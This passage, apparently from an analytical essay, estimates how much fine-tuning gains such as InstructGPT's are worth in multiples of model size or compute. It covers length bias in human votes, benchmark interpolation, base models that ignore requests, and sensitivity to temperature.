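Suppose that some of g comes from a bias, such as a preference for length. If the bias adds e to the log-odds, it multiplies the gain by 10^(e / b). In Arena's 2024 votes, one standard deviation of extra length added about 0.25 to the log-odds (six percentage points in an even contest). The effect of that bias on the multiple depends on how much compute helps:

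| Log-odds added by ten times more compute (b) | Factor by which the bias inflates the multiple |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 316 |

If raters barely notice the difference between a large base model and a small one, a bias of a few percentage points in the win rate can make a modest gain look enormous.

OpenAI's Reddit models are a less extreme case. Going from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters raised the human-feedback models' win rate against the posters' own summaries from 61% to about 70%, or about 0.56 in log-odds per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the five points that length contributed at 6.7B would equal the gain from multiplying model size by about 2.5. This rough estimate from two models suggests that length inflates the size multiple only moderately when size has a clear effect on votes.

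InstructGPT's benchmark scores measure correctness, and interpolating between the 1.3B and 6B versions of GPT-3 converts them into multiples of model size. Tuning the 1.3B model improved its score as much as a 1.1-fold increase in size would on HellaSwag, about 2.5-fold on QuAC, and at best about fourfold, on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the five benchmarks where tuning lowered the score, the multiple is below 1. These are also multiples of training compute, because all the GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text.

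Davidson and colleagues did find a gain of more than 130 on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA and two tests of summarising. But making GPT-3 larger barely helped on any of them. Its share of true answers on TruthfulQA fell from 31.2% at 1.3B parameters to 28.4% at 175B, and its reported score on both summarising tests rose only from 0.182 to 0.196. Ouyang and colleagues list identical scores for the two summarising tests, so one set may be a copying error. Davidson and colleagues warn that their measure stops being meaningful when extra compute doesn't improve performance.

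Their other estimates vary just as much between tests. By one of their methods, Google's fine-tuning of a model on scientific papers was worth a 1,700-fold increase in compute on a set of hard maths problems, but only a fivefold increase on school maths. So a multiple from one test, or from one group of voters, isn't a general measure of how much an improvement is worth.

### When the base model ignores the request

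A correction can also remove part of the lead that reflects real usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175B versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. InstructGPT wrote the story, though its frog passed through the Roman Forum on the way. Ouyang and colleagues picked this prompt to show the difference, but Lin and colleagues describe the same habits in later base models, which repeat the question or make up new ones.

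A contractor who prefers the story to three useless assignments isn't being fooled by its length or its tone.

Failures like this could account for all of InstructGPT's lead. Suppose GPT-3 ignores some share of requests and loses all of those comparisons, InstructGPT never ignores a request, and contractors are evenly divided on the rest. InstructGPT would win 85% of the time if GPT-3 ignored 70% of requests, and 71% if it ignored 42%. GPT-3 probably didn't fail quite that often, and InstructGPT sometimes failed too. But the example shows that a high win rate can reflect a real benefit even if the tuned model's answers are no better when both models attempt the request.

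Tuned models are also less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral's 7B base model scored 6.61 on the first MT-Bench answers with no randomness and no examples, close to the 7.00 it got with Lin and colleagues' prompt. At high temperatures its answers were much worse, while the tuned version did about equally well at every setting. Most users wouldn't know that a base model needs the right temperature, though a researcher could find it.

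The fair comparison therefore depends on who will use the model. A person who types a question into a chat window gets the benefit of tuning over a plain base model, so the 85% is the relevant figure for them. A company that builds a product can write a good prompt once and use it for every customer, so it should look at the 71%, which compares the tuned model with a well-prompted base model, and then allow for the cost of processing the prompt.

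The small InstructGPT was a real improvement for a customer who asked for a story and would otherwise have got more story assignments. But a customer who wanted French translated into English and had a few examples to put in the prompt would have got a better translation from the 175B GPT-3.
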